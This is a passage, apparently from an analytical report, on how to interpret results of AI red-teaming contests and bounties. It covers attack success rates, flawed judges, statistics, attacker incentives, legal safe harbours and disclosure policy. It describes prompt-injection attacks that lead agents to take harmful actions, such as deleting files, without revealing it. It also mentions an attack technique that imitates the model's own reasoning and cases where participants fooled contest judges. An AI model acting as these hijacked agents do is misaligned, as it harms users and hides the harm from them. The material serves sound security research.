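| Success rate of a fixed set of attacks collected from all 13 models | 2.5% | 45% | 18 |

Opus 4.5 withstood 99.5% of attempts, but attackers broke it in a third of the scenarios, so a company could truthfully report the first figure and a critic the second.

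The second row differs from the first because an attack normally counted only if the agent's answer also gave no sign of the manipulation. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its answer gave no sign about 24% of the time, compared with 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The 2% is an estimate, 0.5% divided by 24%.) Someone who fears that an agent will delete files may care little whether it mentions the deletion afterwards. If only the harmful action counts, the ratio between the two models' rates is about half as large.

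The success rate per attempt depends heavily on who is trying. If beginners had made another 12,000 failed attempts against Opus 4.5, doubling the total, its rate would have fallen to about 0.25% even though the model was the same. The share of scenarios broken isn't lowered by failed attempts, but it can rise as more attempts are made, and Gemini 2.5 Pro faced about 530 attempts per scenario while Opus 4.5 faced about 324. A fairer comparison would count the scenarios broken within the first 300 attempts on each scenario for both models.

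### Time and cost

Time to first break is the number of attempts, or hours, before the first success. It gives a defender some idea of how long they have to notice an attack, but it is undefined for targets that nobody broke. Nasr and colleagues report the median number of queries their automated search needed and leave out the scenarios it never broke. On GPT-5 Mini, the search broke 75% of scenarios with no defence and 69% with Prompt Sandwiching, but the median fell from 58 queries to 38, as if the defence had made the attack faster. With Spotlighting, the median was 73.5 queries, but the search broke only 47% of scenarios, so the median across all scenarios is more than 800 queries, the most the search could use.

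One solution is to report the share of targets broken after 1, 10 and 100 tries. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper on the larger contest of spring 2025, does this for a selection of that contest's attacks. With one query, most models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the target behaviours. With ten queries, the share was close to 100% for most models. These attacks had already worked on some model, so the figures apply only to an attacker who already has a good collection of attacks.

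The effort needed for a break can be even harder to define. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker needs 200 attempts per success on average, and at 8.5% about 12. If each attempt took two minutes, that would be nearly seven hours versus 24 minutes. But these averages include both skilled and unskilled people. In the bounty on the final version of Anthropic's classifiers, described earlier, the only high-risk attack took 30 hours, while all participants together spent about 1,736. The 30 hours are closer to what a skilled attacker working alone would need, while the total is closer to what is needed by someone who has to pay a crowd because nobody knows in advance who will succeed.

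### What differed besides the models

Participants in the 2026 contest could switch between models and scenarios at any time. Hidden model names kept them from targeting a particular company, but they could still leave a difficult target for an easier one. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 10% of the time in one scenario and 0.1% in another. The model's overall rate is about 5% if people divide their attempts equally, but 9% if they make 90% of their attempts in the easier scenario.

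The models also didn't all face the same tasks. Three could not read images, so they skipped the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer through screenshots. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in those scenarios and 8.9% of the time in scenarios with tools such as email. Without the screenshot scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have had the highest attack success rate, but by a much smaller margin. The organisers switched off "thinking", the reasoning that some models write before they answer, for most models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Kimi K2. When they later tested Kimi K2 both ways on the collected attacks, 30% succeeded with thinking and 35% without, so the setting can affect the success rate.

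Attackers learn during a contest, which is unfair to models added late. OpenAI's o3 was added near the end of the 2025 contest, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. GPT-5.1 was added to the 2026 contest only for the last wave, when attackers had already practised on the other models.

Duplicates and prizes also affect the count. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies, so an attempt that differed from another by a comma counted as new. The 2025 contest awarded prizes for the total number of successes, which gave people a good reason to repeat one method many times. The contest of Nasr and colleagues awarded prizes for short attacks, which encouraged people to keep trimming an attack that already worked. Both the failed and the successful trimmed versions entered the success rate. The same people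 could therefore produce different rates against the same model under the two sets of rules.

### Why a filter seemed to help attackers

The human contest run by Nasr and colleagues gives the clearest reason for caution. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% succeeded with it. The success rate was higher with PromptGuard on five of the six models in that test. Across all five defences in the contest, 30 pairs of results compare the same model and task with and without a defence. The success rate was higher with the defence in 17 pairs, lower in ten and equal in three.

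Prompt Sandwiching and Spotlighting change what the model reads, so they might confuse it. But PromptGuard only blocks suspicious text, so the people or the attacks must have differed between the two versions, or chance must have had a large effect.

An invented example shows how a useful filter can appear harmful. Suppose experts succeed with 60% of their submissions and everyone else with 3%, and a filter reduces these rates to 40% and 2%. If experts make 10% of the submissions without the filter and 50% of those with it, then

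without the filter: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 3% = 8.7%

with the filter: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21%

The filter stops a third of the attacks that would have worked for each group, yet the overall success rate more than doubles because experts make a larger share of the attempts on the defended version. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Such a shift could well happen, for instance if beginners gave up on the defended version.

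In a controlled trial, the organiser would randomly assign participants to two groups, each attacking a different version, give everyone the same number of attempts, and keep the groups from sharing attacks. Large differences in skill between the groups would then be unlikely, and statistical analysis could account for small ones. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, as in a good trial, participants didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. But they could choose their challenges and how much effort to spend on each. The contest is therefore poor evidence of how much any defence helped, though it is good evidence that these defences can be broken, since one success is enough to show that.

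### Judges that make mistakes

Whether an attack counts as a success also depends on the judge. In the 2026 contest, a language model scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, and an attack could succeed only if the answer scored above 7 on each. Dziemian and colleagues chose this threshold from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. With a lower threshold, more of the same answers would have counted as successes.

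The 2025 contest judged attacks with programs, panels of three language models, or both. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, some attacks satisfied these judges without meeting the real goal. One task was to make an agent write French, which its rules forbade, and a participant passed by having it repeat a single French word that looks almost English. Another task was to make the agent knowingly overcharge for insulin, but a participant convinced it that the insulin was ten times as concentrated, so the higher price seemed fair.

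In the two contests that allowed appeals, the 2025 one and that of Nasr and colleagues, participants could ask for a human review if the judge wrongly rejected their attack, but they had no reason to appeal an undeserved success. Appeals therefore corrected errors mainly in one direction, which on its own raises the attack success rate.

Small judging errors distort the results most for the strongest models. Suppose the true attack success rate is 0.5% on one model and 8.5% on another, and the judge wrongly counts 0.5% of failed attacks as successes. The measured rates are then about 1.0% and 9.0%. The weaker model's rate barely changes, but half of the successes recorded against the stronger model are false, and the ratio between the two rates drops from 17 to 9.

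*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a position paper by Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes another way a judge can produce misleading scores. If a defender screens answers with a filter that resembles the judge, the filter removes the answers the judge would have counted as harmful. The defence then gets a nearly perfect score, even if harmful answers that both the filter and the judge miss still reach the user.

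### How many independent attempts were there?

Dziemian and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the attack success rate on three kinds of agent: 4.68% to 4.96% for agents with tools, 2.96% to 3.31% for agents that operate a computer, and 2.41% to 2.62% for coding agents. These intervals are about as narrow as they would be if every attempt were independent, but attempts by the same person aren't independent, because they all depend on that person's skill.

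A standard correction uses the correlation ρ between the results of two attempts by the same person. If everyone makes m attempts, the variance of the overall success rate is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what independent attempts would give. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, or about 585 each. Nobody has published ρ for this contest, so take 0.01 as an assumption. This sounds tiny, but with an average success rate of 3.2% it means that people's individual success rates have a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. Differences of that size are easy to believe. The variance is then 1 + 584 × 0.01, or about 6.8 times as large, and the confidence interval is √6.8, or about 2.6 times, as wide.

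The true figure is worse because participation was very uneven. When people make unequal numbers of attempts, m is the average number of attempts per person, weighted by how many attempts each person made. The top 50 participants made about 88% of the attempts, roughly 4,780 each, and the others made about 79 each. Even ignoring differences within each group, m is 0.88 × 4,780 + 0.12 × 79, or about 4,200.

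| Assumption | Variance, compared with independent attempts | 95% interval for the overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts independent | 1 | 3.12% to 3.25% |
| ρ = 0.01, equal participation | 6.8 | 3.01% to 3.36% |
| ρ = 0.01, actual share of the top 50 | 43 | 2.75% to 3.62% |

In the last row, the 271,588 attempts give about as much information as 6,300 independent ones. The interval is still narrow enough to be useful, but more than six times as wide as in the first row. If the published intervals for the three kinds of agent were only three times as wide, those for computer operation and coding would overlap.

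No plausible correction would erase the gap between 0.5% and 8.5%, but smaller gaps are less certain. Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5. With about 21,000 attempts per model, the contest average, this difference would be statistically significant if the attempts were independent. But if people also spread their effort evenly over the 13 models, ρ = 0.01 would make the intervals about twice as wide, and a simple comparison of the two rates would no longer be significant. Comparing each person's results on the two models could recover some precision, since a skilled attacker is skilled against both.

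An organiser with the full records can resample them instead of guessing ρ. This means drawing 464 participants at random from the list, allowing repeats, recalculating the success rate from all those participants' attempts, and doing this several thousand times. The spread of the results shows how much the rate depends on who took part. The 41 scenarios are a sample too, so anyone generalising beyond them should also resample the scenarios.

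No such calculation corrects for faulty judges, late arrivals or free choice of target. A wider interval accounts only for chance, and these problems would remain with any number of participants.

### Can organisers reuse the attacks?

Replaying old attacks removes several of these problems, because every model is tested on the same texts. It is also cheap, since running the attacks from the 2025 contest on other models cost around $1,000, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, while the contest's prizes cost $171,800.

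Dziemian and colleagues collected up to nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario, 2,679 in total, and ran them on all 13 models and two more. Success depended strongly on which model an attack had originally broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on Opus 4.5 only 1% to 5% of the time. None of the 276 attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5, although 25% to 64% worked on the more vulnerable models.

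They explain this by saying that an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness to get past strong safety training, and that other models share this weakness. The 2025 contest showed the same tendency, so it is probably not a coincidence in one set of attacks. But the size of the effect is uncertain. People may have developed an attack on models that were easier to break before trying it on Opus 4.5, in which case it would naturally work on those models. The 44 attacks also come only from the minority of scenarios in which somebody broke Opus 4.5. If those scenarios were easier for attackers in general, almost any attack collected from them would do well on other models.

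Because of this asymmetry, the result of a test built from old attacks depends on which models those attacks originally broke. A set taken from Qwen3 VL would give Opus 4.5 a perfect score. The full set of 2,679 attacks is better, but only 44 of them had broken Opus 4.5, while 344 had broken Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 2.5% in the first table corresponds to about 67 successes against Opus 4.5, and about a third or more of these came from the 44 attacks that had already broken it. In the live contest, attacks succeeded far more often against Gemini 2.5 Pro than against any other model, but in the fixed set they succeeded more often against Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) than against Gemini (45%).

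#### Repeat runs

An attack that worked once may not work again, even on the same model, because language models choose their words partly at random. The contest usually recorded only one result for each attack. When the organisers repeated the collected attacks on the Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded, so in some cases nearly half may have failed.

A collection of successful attacks also includes some that worked by luck. If people try 1,000 attacks that each have a 5% chance of success, about 50 will succeed, but only two or three of those will succeed on the next run. A single test can also miss a useful attack. One with a 50% chance of success will fail the test half the time, although a real attacker who repeats it will probably succeed. Dziemian and colleagues accept that one run per attack can be unreliable and would prefer several. Running each attack ten times would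 separate the lucky ones from the dependable ones.

#### Old attacks and new models

Of the collected attacks, 16% worked on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of that gap arises because the organisers included 344 attacks chosen for having worked on the older model. But even if all 344 worked again, leaving them out would only lower the older model's rate to about 37%, so the newer model seems to resist these attacks better. Nobody had tailored the attacks to the newer model, so the result doesn't show whether it would also better resist attackers who did. In Google DeepMind's 2026 tests, described earlier, recent Gemini models resisted old attacks much better than new ones.

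Sets of attacks also become less useful as tests over time because developers learn from them. The organisers of the 2026 contest gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on the open ones. These attacks help laboratories repair their models, but a laboratory that trains on them can no longer use them as an independent test. To slow this, the organisers published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen3 VL and on no closed model, and kept the rest private.

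They also plan to hold new contests every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. That keeps the attacks up to date but makes the results harder to compare over time. If the average success rate fell from 3% to 2%, the models might be stronger, the scenarios harder or the crowd weaker. Examination boards face a similar problem and solve it by repeating a few secret questions each year. A contest could keep one open model and a few unpublished scenarios unchanged. Any change in the success rate on those would then come from the attackers or from chance.

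### Has evaluation become harder?

Rando and colleagues argue that results for language models are harder to interpret than those for image classifiers. Unlike altered photographs, jailbreaks have no agreed definition of success and no natural limit on what the attacker may change. Even deciding what counts as an attack can be difficult. For example, if a user supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the model produces harmful text, but the user has gained nothing.

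Experiments are also harder to repeat, because companies update many of the leading systems without announcing it, and a system may include filters that outsiders can't see. A team that gets a lower success rate six months later may not know whether its attack was worse, the model was better, or the company had blocked that particular attack.

Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that researchers finally face real security problems, which were always messy, instead of convenient substitutes. Another is that preventing jailbreaks may be easier than classifying images correctly, because some content should never appear in any context. They answer that an attacker can split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. A further reply is that newer models are harder to attack, to which they respond that the average case has probably improved but the worst case has barely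 changed, since most models still give harmful answers under attack.

The title claims more than these arguments support, because researchers who can't measure progress reliably can't be sure that there has been none. The arguments are also weaker for prompt injection than for jailbreaks because, as the paper acknowledges, the attacker's goal in prompt injection is often clear, and a program can check whether, for example, an agent sent an email. The contest figures for agents therefore have a firmer basis than most jailbreak scores, though they share the problems of unlimited attacks and changing systems.

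Rando and colleagues recommend that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. One convincing break may be enough to expose a danger. They recommend small, precisely defined problems for advancing understanding, because researchers can compare methods on them.

### What organisers should disclose

The most useful thing an organiser could publish is a table with one row for every attempt. Each row would list the model, the scenario, the time, an anonymous number for the person, whether that person asked for a verdict, and what each judge decided. The table need not include any attack text, so it would give criminals little help. Outsiders could use it to calculate all the measures discussed here, count people instead of attempts, and check whether people attacked a model early or late.

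Readers also need to know the exact version and date of each model, whether thinking was on, and which filters were active. The organiser should explain how participants chose their targets, what they could see, what they could win prizes for, and which attempts were removed as duplicates. If the paper compares a system with and without a defence, it should state whether participants were randomly assigned to the two versions.

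Experts should check the judges' decisions on a random sample of successes and another of failures, and the organiser should publish both error rates. The organiser should also state whether the calculation of each confidence interval treated attempts, people or scenarios as independent. If a model was tested with replayed attacks, the organiser should report which models those attacks had originally broken and how many times each attack was run.

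## What keeps people attacking and sharing what they find?

In October 2026, Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, described a shortage of skilled attackers to Kahn. The shortage had not yet reduced the community of about 15,000 around the company's public platform, the Arena, but Fredrikson said the community "definitely would be shrinking" if Gray Swan had not worked hard to keep people interested.

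Fredrikson has a commercial interest in this account. His company sells testing to AI developers, and a developer who believes skilled attackers are scarce has more reason to pay a company that can find them. The 15,000 figure also counts people on Discord, an online chat service, where someone can belong to a group without attacking anything. Six weeks later, Gray Swan (2026) claimed "more than 23,000 red-teamers" without explaining how it had counted them.

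Far fewer than 15,000 members are active. Almost 2,000 people took part in the company's spring 2025 contest, and 464, about 3% of the membership, took part in the later one reported by Dziemian and colleagues. Since 50 people made most of the attempts in that later contest, losing 20 regular participants could matter more than losing 5,000 inactive members.

Participation fell from almost 2,000 people to 464, which seems to support Fredrikson, but the prize money also fell, from $171,800 to $40,000. Both contests offered about $86 per participant. The contest run by Nasr and colleagues attracted over 500 people with $20,000, or less than $40 each, so turnout doesn't follow prize money exactly. Still, fewer people may have taken part because the prizes were smaller, not because they had lost interest.

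### Money

Most attackers earn little. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, who made $10,000 from more than 1,000 Arena challenges in almost a year, or less than $10 per challenge. He had started because he enjoyed watching models fail. Payments in Anthropic's two tests of its classifiers, described earlier, came to about $20 per estimated hour of work in the closed bounty and $15 in the public trial. People with the necessary skills could usually earn more elsewhere, so those who stay must also have other motives.

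How organisers divide the prize money matters, as well as the total. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden biology questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions and again offered $25,000, this time to the first person to get them all answered with one prompt. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and made the bounty an ongoing private programme.

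A prize for the first success becomes less attractive as more capable people compete for it. If 20 equally skilled people try for $25,000, the average payout is $1,250 each, but 19 get nothing. If each works for 100 hours, the average pay is $12.50 an hour. Someone who suspects a rival is close to succeeding may reasonably decide not to start. OpenAI also gives smaller awards for partial successes, which reduces the risk, but it decides case by case whether to pay them.

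Rewards also have to rise as models improve. In the contest of Dziemian and colleagues, attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 17 times as often as attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, so a success against Opus would have to pay 17 times as much to be equally attractive. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, but they could see how often they failed. They made about 19,600 attempts against Gemini and 12,000 against Opus. The difference may have other causes, but flat payments give attackers a reason to abandon the systems whose weaknesses are hardest to find.

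Gray Swan's contest of October 2026 offered $300,000 for indirect prompt injections, by far the largest prizes of the contests discussed here, and released new scenarios every week until 2 November. At $86 in prizes per participant, it would attract about 3,500 people. A turnout of a few hundred would be better evidence of a shrinking pool of participants than the earlier drop in turnout, though harder tasks might also keep people away.

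Ordinary software flaws can earn an individual much more. In November 2026, OpenAI raised the rewards in its security bounty. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), a critical flaw in a main product can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. The bonuses go to researchers who write good reports, have a long record with the programme or test new features. In one of OpenAI's examples, cited in Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, the reward for a flaw that would let an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* describes the old rates as low and reports that one team received only $5,000 for a flaw that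 exposed private chats.

People who are good at manipulating models can't claim most of this money. OpenAI (2026) opened a separate safety bounty in March 2026 that covers attacks on agents but excludes jailbreaks, which the company handles in occasional private campaigns. To qualify, an attack that hijacks a user's agent has to work at least 50% of the time. This rule means staff don't have to investigate lucky results, but it also excludes some dangerous attacks. If an attack works 20% of the time and tries are independent, someone who sends ten emails has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

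Hardly any organisers pay people to improve on someone else's attack. Nasr and colleagues came close with their bonus for the shortest successful attack, which a latecomer could win with a shorter one. But contestants still had no reason to share their work, and prizes for the first success encourage them to hide it. An organiser could publish successful methods during the contest and split later prizes between a method's inventor and whoever extended it. Judges would then have to decide who had borrowed what, which could be difficult when several people know the same online guides.

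In another arrangement, the attackers supply the prize money. Stormrae (2026), a company that runs such contests, reports that 14,959 people tried to trick an AI agent that controlled a pot of cryptocurrency. Five succeeded and received more than $28,000 in total. Participants paid to send messages, and 70% of their payments went into the pot. If the pot had no other source, participants as a group paid about $40,000 and got back $28,000. These are the company's own figures, but if they are roughly right, plenty of people are willing to try. Participants averaged only 4.3 messages each, though, which leaves little time to study a well-defended system. The high turnout is therefore compatible with the shortage Fredrikson describes, which is of people who are both capable and willing.

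### Training and tools

Gray Swan is responding to the shortage by training more people. According to Kahn, the redesigned Arena has beginners' challenges that stay open between big contests, certificates to show employers, and a way for the best performers to join paid testing work. Keeping the easy challenges open is sensible because newcomers who discover red teaming between contests would otherwise have nothing to do. Getting beginners past the easy challenges is harder. In the contest reported by Bozdemir and colleagues, almost everyone solved the first task, but only a third solved the last. To judge a training scheme, an organiser would need to know how many beginners go on to break a current model, and can't infer that from the number of certificates.

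Newcomers also need something to practise on. Dziemian and colleagues published their contest's software, so anyone can try attacking a model in the same scenarios. Attack programs are harder to get, because developers and researchers often keep them private. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI uses only internally. In a copy of Dziemian and colleagues' contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios it had not trained on, while people had succeeded in only a small share. The comparison doesn't show how much effort each side made. But if a developer has already used such a program to find and fix the easier weaknesses, beginners will have fewer early successes to encourage them.

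### Recognition

Researchers can gain more from publishing an attack than from winning a prize. Bug hunters get a similar reward from CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public list of software vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2025) assigns these numbers to flaws that outsiders find in its products and promises to credit the finders. Its policy covers technical flaws that threaten its systems, software or data, so it probably offers little to someone who has found a new way to prompt a model into breaking its rules.

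Contest participants can get less credit than their work deserves. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, four people each contributed a family of widely effective attacks, and the paper calls them "individual users". Its 31 authors work for Gray Swan, AI companies and government institutes. An organiser could offer participants co-authorship at almost no cost, though some may prefer to stay anonymous.

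Secrecy agreements remove most of this reward. Everyone accepted into OpenAI's biology bounty has to sign one, and the published terms for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A professional tester may not mind, but a doctoral student who needs publications gives up much more. These terms may therefore discourage university researchers even when the prize is large.

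### Legal protection and access

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others barred jailbreaking and similar tests. A company could close a researcher's account or sue. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator copied existing works. Suspended users could lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and bans on their credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

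Many researchers need the same account for the rest of their work, so they have more to lose from a risky test. Longpre and colleagues report that some therefore chose milder subjects or told only close contacts what they had found. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues. As they acknowledge, it leaves out people who gave up or never started, so it can't show how many attackers the rules have driven away.

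"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two promises, which it calls safe harbours. The legal one is a promise not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows the company's rules for reporting flaws. Those rules would require researchers to report a flaw promptly, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. The technical one is a promise to try not to suspend these researchers' accounts and to restore any suspended by mistake. Researchers need both, because someone who is safe from a lawsuit can still lose access to the model.

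Longpre and colleagues would base protection on conduct rather than identity, so criminals who claimed to be researchers would still lose it if they broke the law or the reporting rules. This rule works better for protection from lawsuits than from account suspensions, because a court can examine someone's conduct afterwards, while a company has to react to a forbidden request before it knows what the user will do with the answer.

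They suggest two options for accounts. Universities and nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or the company could give suspended users a transparent appeal. Advance approval is safer for the company, but it might exclude talented outsiders such as the lawyer who led the original Arena. Anyone could use an appeal, but they would lose access while waiting for a decision.

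A critic can't rely on a company's promise to protect good-faith research if the company alone decides what counts as good faith, as Meta and Anthropic did in 2024. A company also can't protect anyone from criminal charges, though the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers. The Library of Congress later ruled that prompt injection and getting around usage limits don't violate the main US law against breaking digital locks, according to Dark Reading's *Library of Congress Offers AI Legal Guidance to Researchers*. But the Library refused to create a general exemption for researchers, and other anti-hacking laws may still apply to them.

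Companies have been slow to offer researchers legal protection. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft by Longpre and colleagues, but the researchers still found its scope unclear. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne, the bug bounty website, published standard terms for its customers to adopt. A company that adopts them agrees to authorise good-faith AI testing, take no legal action over it, waive some of its terms of service and support researchers if someone else sues, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026).

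These terms include most of the proposed legal safe harbour, but the article names no company that had adopted them. They also apply only to systems the adopting company owns or controls. An attack on an agent may pass through the website or email service of another firm that has made no such promise. OpenAI's safety bounty has a similar gap, since anyone testing the links between agents and outside tools must obey the tool owners' terms.

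Contests avoid many of these difficulties because the organiser provides a simulated environment and permission to attack it. But the organiser also chooses the models and scenarios, so someone who suspects a problem in a product that no contest covers still needs legal protection and an account.

Reporting a flaw can be difficult even with permission. Longpre and colleagues found no common practice on whether to warn a company before publishing or how much to reveal, and some companies were much more likely to reply than others. An attack that breaks a very robust model often works on its competitors too, so the finder would ideally warn a dozen companies, each with its own reporting procedure. A shared reporting office could save researchers much of this unpaid work.

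### Publish or keep secret?

Organisers differ a great deal in how much they let outsiders see.

| Programme | What the public receives | Who receives more |
|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 contest | The teams' code | Nobody needs to |
| Contest of Dziemian and colleagues | Statistics, testing software and 95 successful attacks | Each participating company gets attacks on its own and open models, and the British and US government AI institutes get everything |
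| OpenAI's biology bounty | Nothing from participants, who sign a secrecy agreement | OpenAI |

The main argument for secrecy is that criminals could use published attacks. A company can fix an ordinary software flaw before the finder publishes it, but a jailbreak is harder to fix because blocking one wording may leave similar ones working. The same jailbreak may also work on competitors' models. Publishing a method that gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon could do enormous harm, and other researchers could learn most of what they need without seeing the text of the attack.

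But secrecy makes it harder for others to learn. The 95 published attacks are about 1% of the successful ones, and none had worked on a closed model. A university team that uses them to develop a defence is therefore working with unusually weak attacks, while large companies can study much better ones. An attacker who can't see earlier work may also spend weeks rediscovering a known method.

Outsiders can't check secret results either. If a company reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak, we need to know whether 200 people worked for months or ten people tried for an afternoon. Anthropic published the number of participants, their estimated hours and the number of successful attacks for its classifier bounties without releasing the attacks. OpenAI could do the same for its biology bounty. A government institute with access to the full records could also confirm a company's claims,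 but it would need to be independent of the contest. The British institute was not independent of the contest of Dziemian and colleagues, which it helped to sponsor and design.

How long to keep an attack secret depends on the harm it could cause. Ninety days may be enough for an attack that makes a shopping agent buy the wrong item, because the company can change what the agent is allowed to do. For an attack involving biological weapons, even a few years might be too short. Applying the same secrecy rule to both would either endanger the public or keep a lot of harmless material secret.

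### What defenders get, and what happens when one side stops

A company that supplies models to a contest can use the successful attacks to improve its product, which gives it a reason to keep paying for more. In the contest of Dziemian and colleagues, the technique with the highest success rate was inserting text that imitated the model's own reasoning. Help Net Security reports that an early version of GPT-Red found a method with the same name that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. After OpenAI trained its newer models on GPT-Red's attacks, the method fooled GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. OpenAI had received the contest's attacks on its own models, so GPT-Red may have learned the idea from people, or it may have found it independently.

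Academic defenders have no product to improve and depend more on prizes, rankings and publications. A contest can reward them even when every defence fails, as long as its scoring separates stronger defences from weaker ones. The SaTML organisers did this by counting how many teams had broken each chatbot. The proposed Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest reserved its main defence prize for a model that never failed. It apparently never got past its warm-up, which left the many capable attackers of 2018 with no defences to attack.

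The RobustBench ranking has also had few new defences since 2024, by which time many researchers had turned to language models. Attackers can still work on the old models, but a new attack on a network that few people use will attract little attention.

If attackers stop instead, scores can't fall, so a year without new attacks may look exactly like a year in which defences withstood them. The MeanSparse model, for example, would now rank first on RobustBench if nobody had adapted an attack to it.

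The people who check reports can stop too. Clubic reports that curl, a free program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving many unreliable reports, some of them written with AI. Curl is ordinary software, but AI bounties are vulnerable to the same problem. If each report takes an hour to check, finding one real flaw takes an average of five hours when 20% of reports are valid and 20 hours when 5% are. More reports can therefore make a programme worse if a smaller share of them are valid. OpenAI's new bonuses include an extra 15% for a reproducible demonstration, which gives finders a reason to do more of the checking themselves.

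### Sponsors whose own models are under test

The AI developers Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes in Gray Swan's $300,000 contest. Developers are the obvious sponsors because they have money and need the attacks, but they also have an interest in the scores. Gray Swan depends on developers in other ways too. Forbes lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance among the laboratories Gray Swan works for, and reports that Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan also uses the Arena's attacks to train its own products, an automated attacker and a filter.

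A sponsor can influence a result without falsifying anything, for example by helping to choose the scenarios, asking for a particular version of its model, or declining to return after a bad score. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios for Dziemian and colleagues' contest, and 17 of the paper's 31 authors worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. The Claude and GPT models did best, which might look suspicious, but the paper also reports that Amazon's and Meta's models were among the more vulnerable. Hiding the models' names made it harder for attackers to favour a sponsor.

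Repeated contests give sponsors another advantage, because sponsors can train on the attacks from the previous contest. If a sponsor's score then improves more than a competitor's, the cause may be access to that data rather than a better method of defence. The sponsor's product may well be safer as a result, but a buyer comparing the two scores should know which company had the data.

Gray Swan has tried to separate some of its public results from its private work. In December 2026, it launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 public benchmarks, 12 of them developed with the chip maker Nvidia. The company says that it pays for these evaluations itself, keeps full control over what it publishes and follows a published policy on conflicts of interest, but some of its money comes from the laboratories it rates. In its first test of how often models cheat on a task's scoring, models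 from Anthropic and OpenAI, both customers, had the lowest rates. Outsiders can check the results, which makes favouritism easier to detect.

An organiser could reduce this dependence by having sponsors pay into a common fund before anyone chooses the models, and by making them agree in advance to let the organiser publish every score. It could also include openly available models, which it can test without the developer's permission. Sponsors may not accept these terms, and Gray Swan would then have to choose between stricter rules and a larger prize fund.
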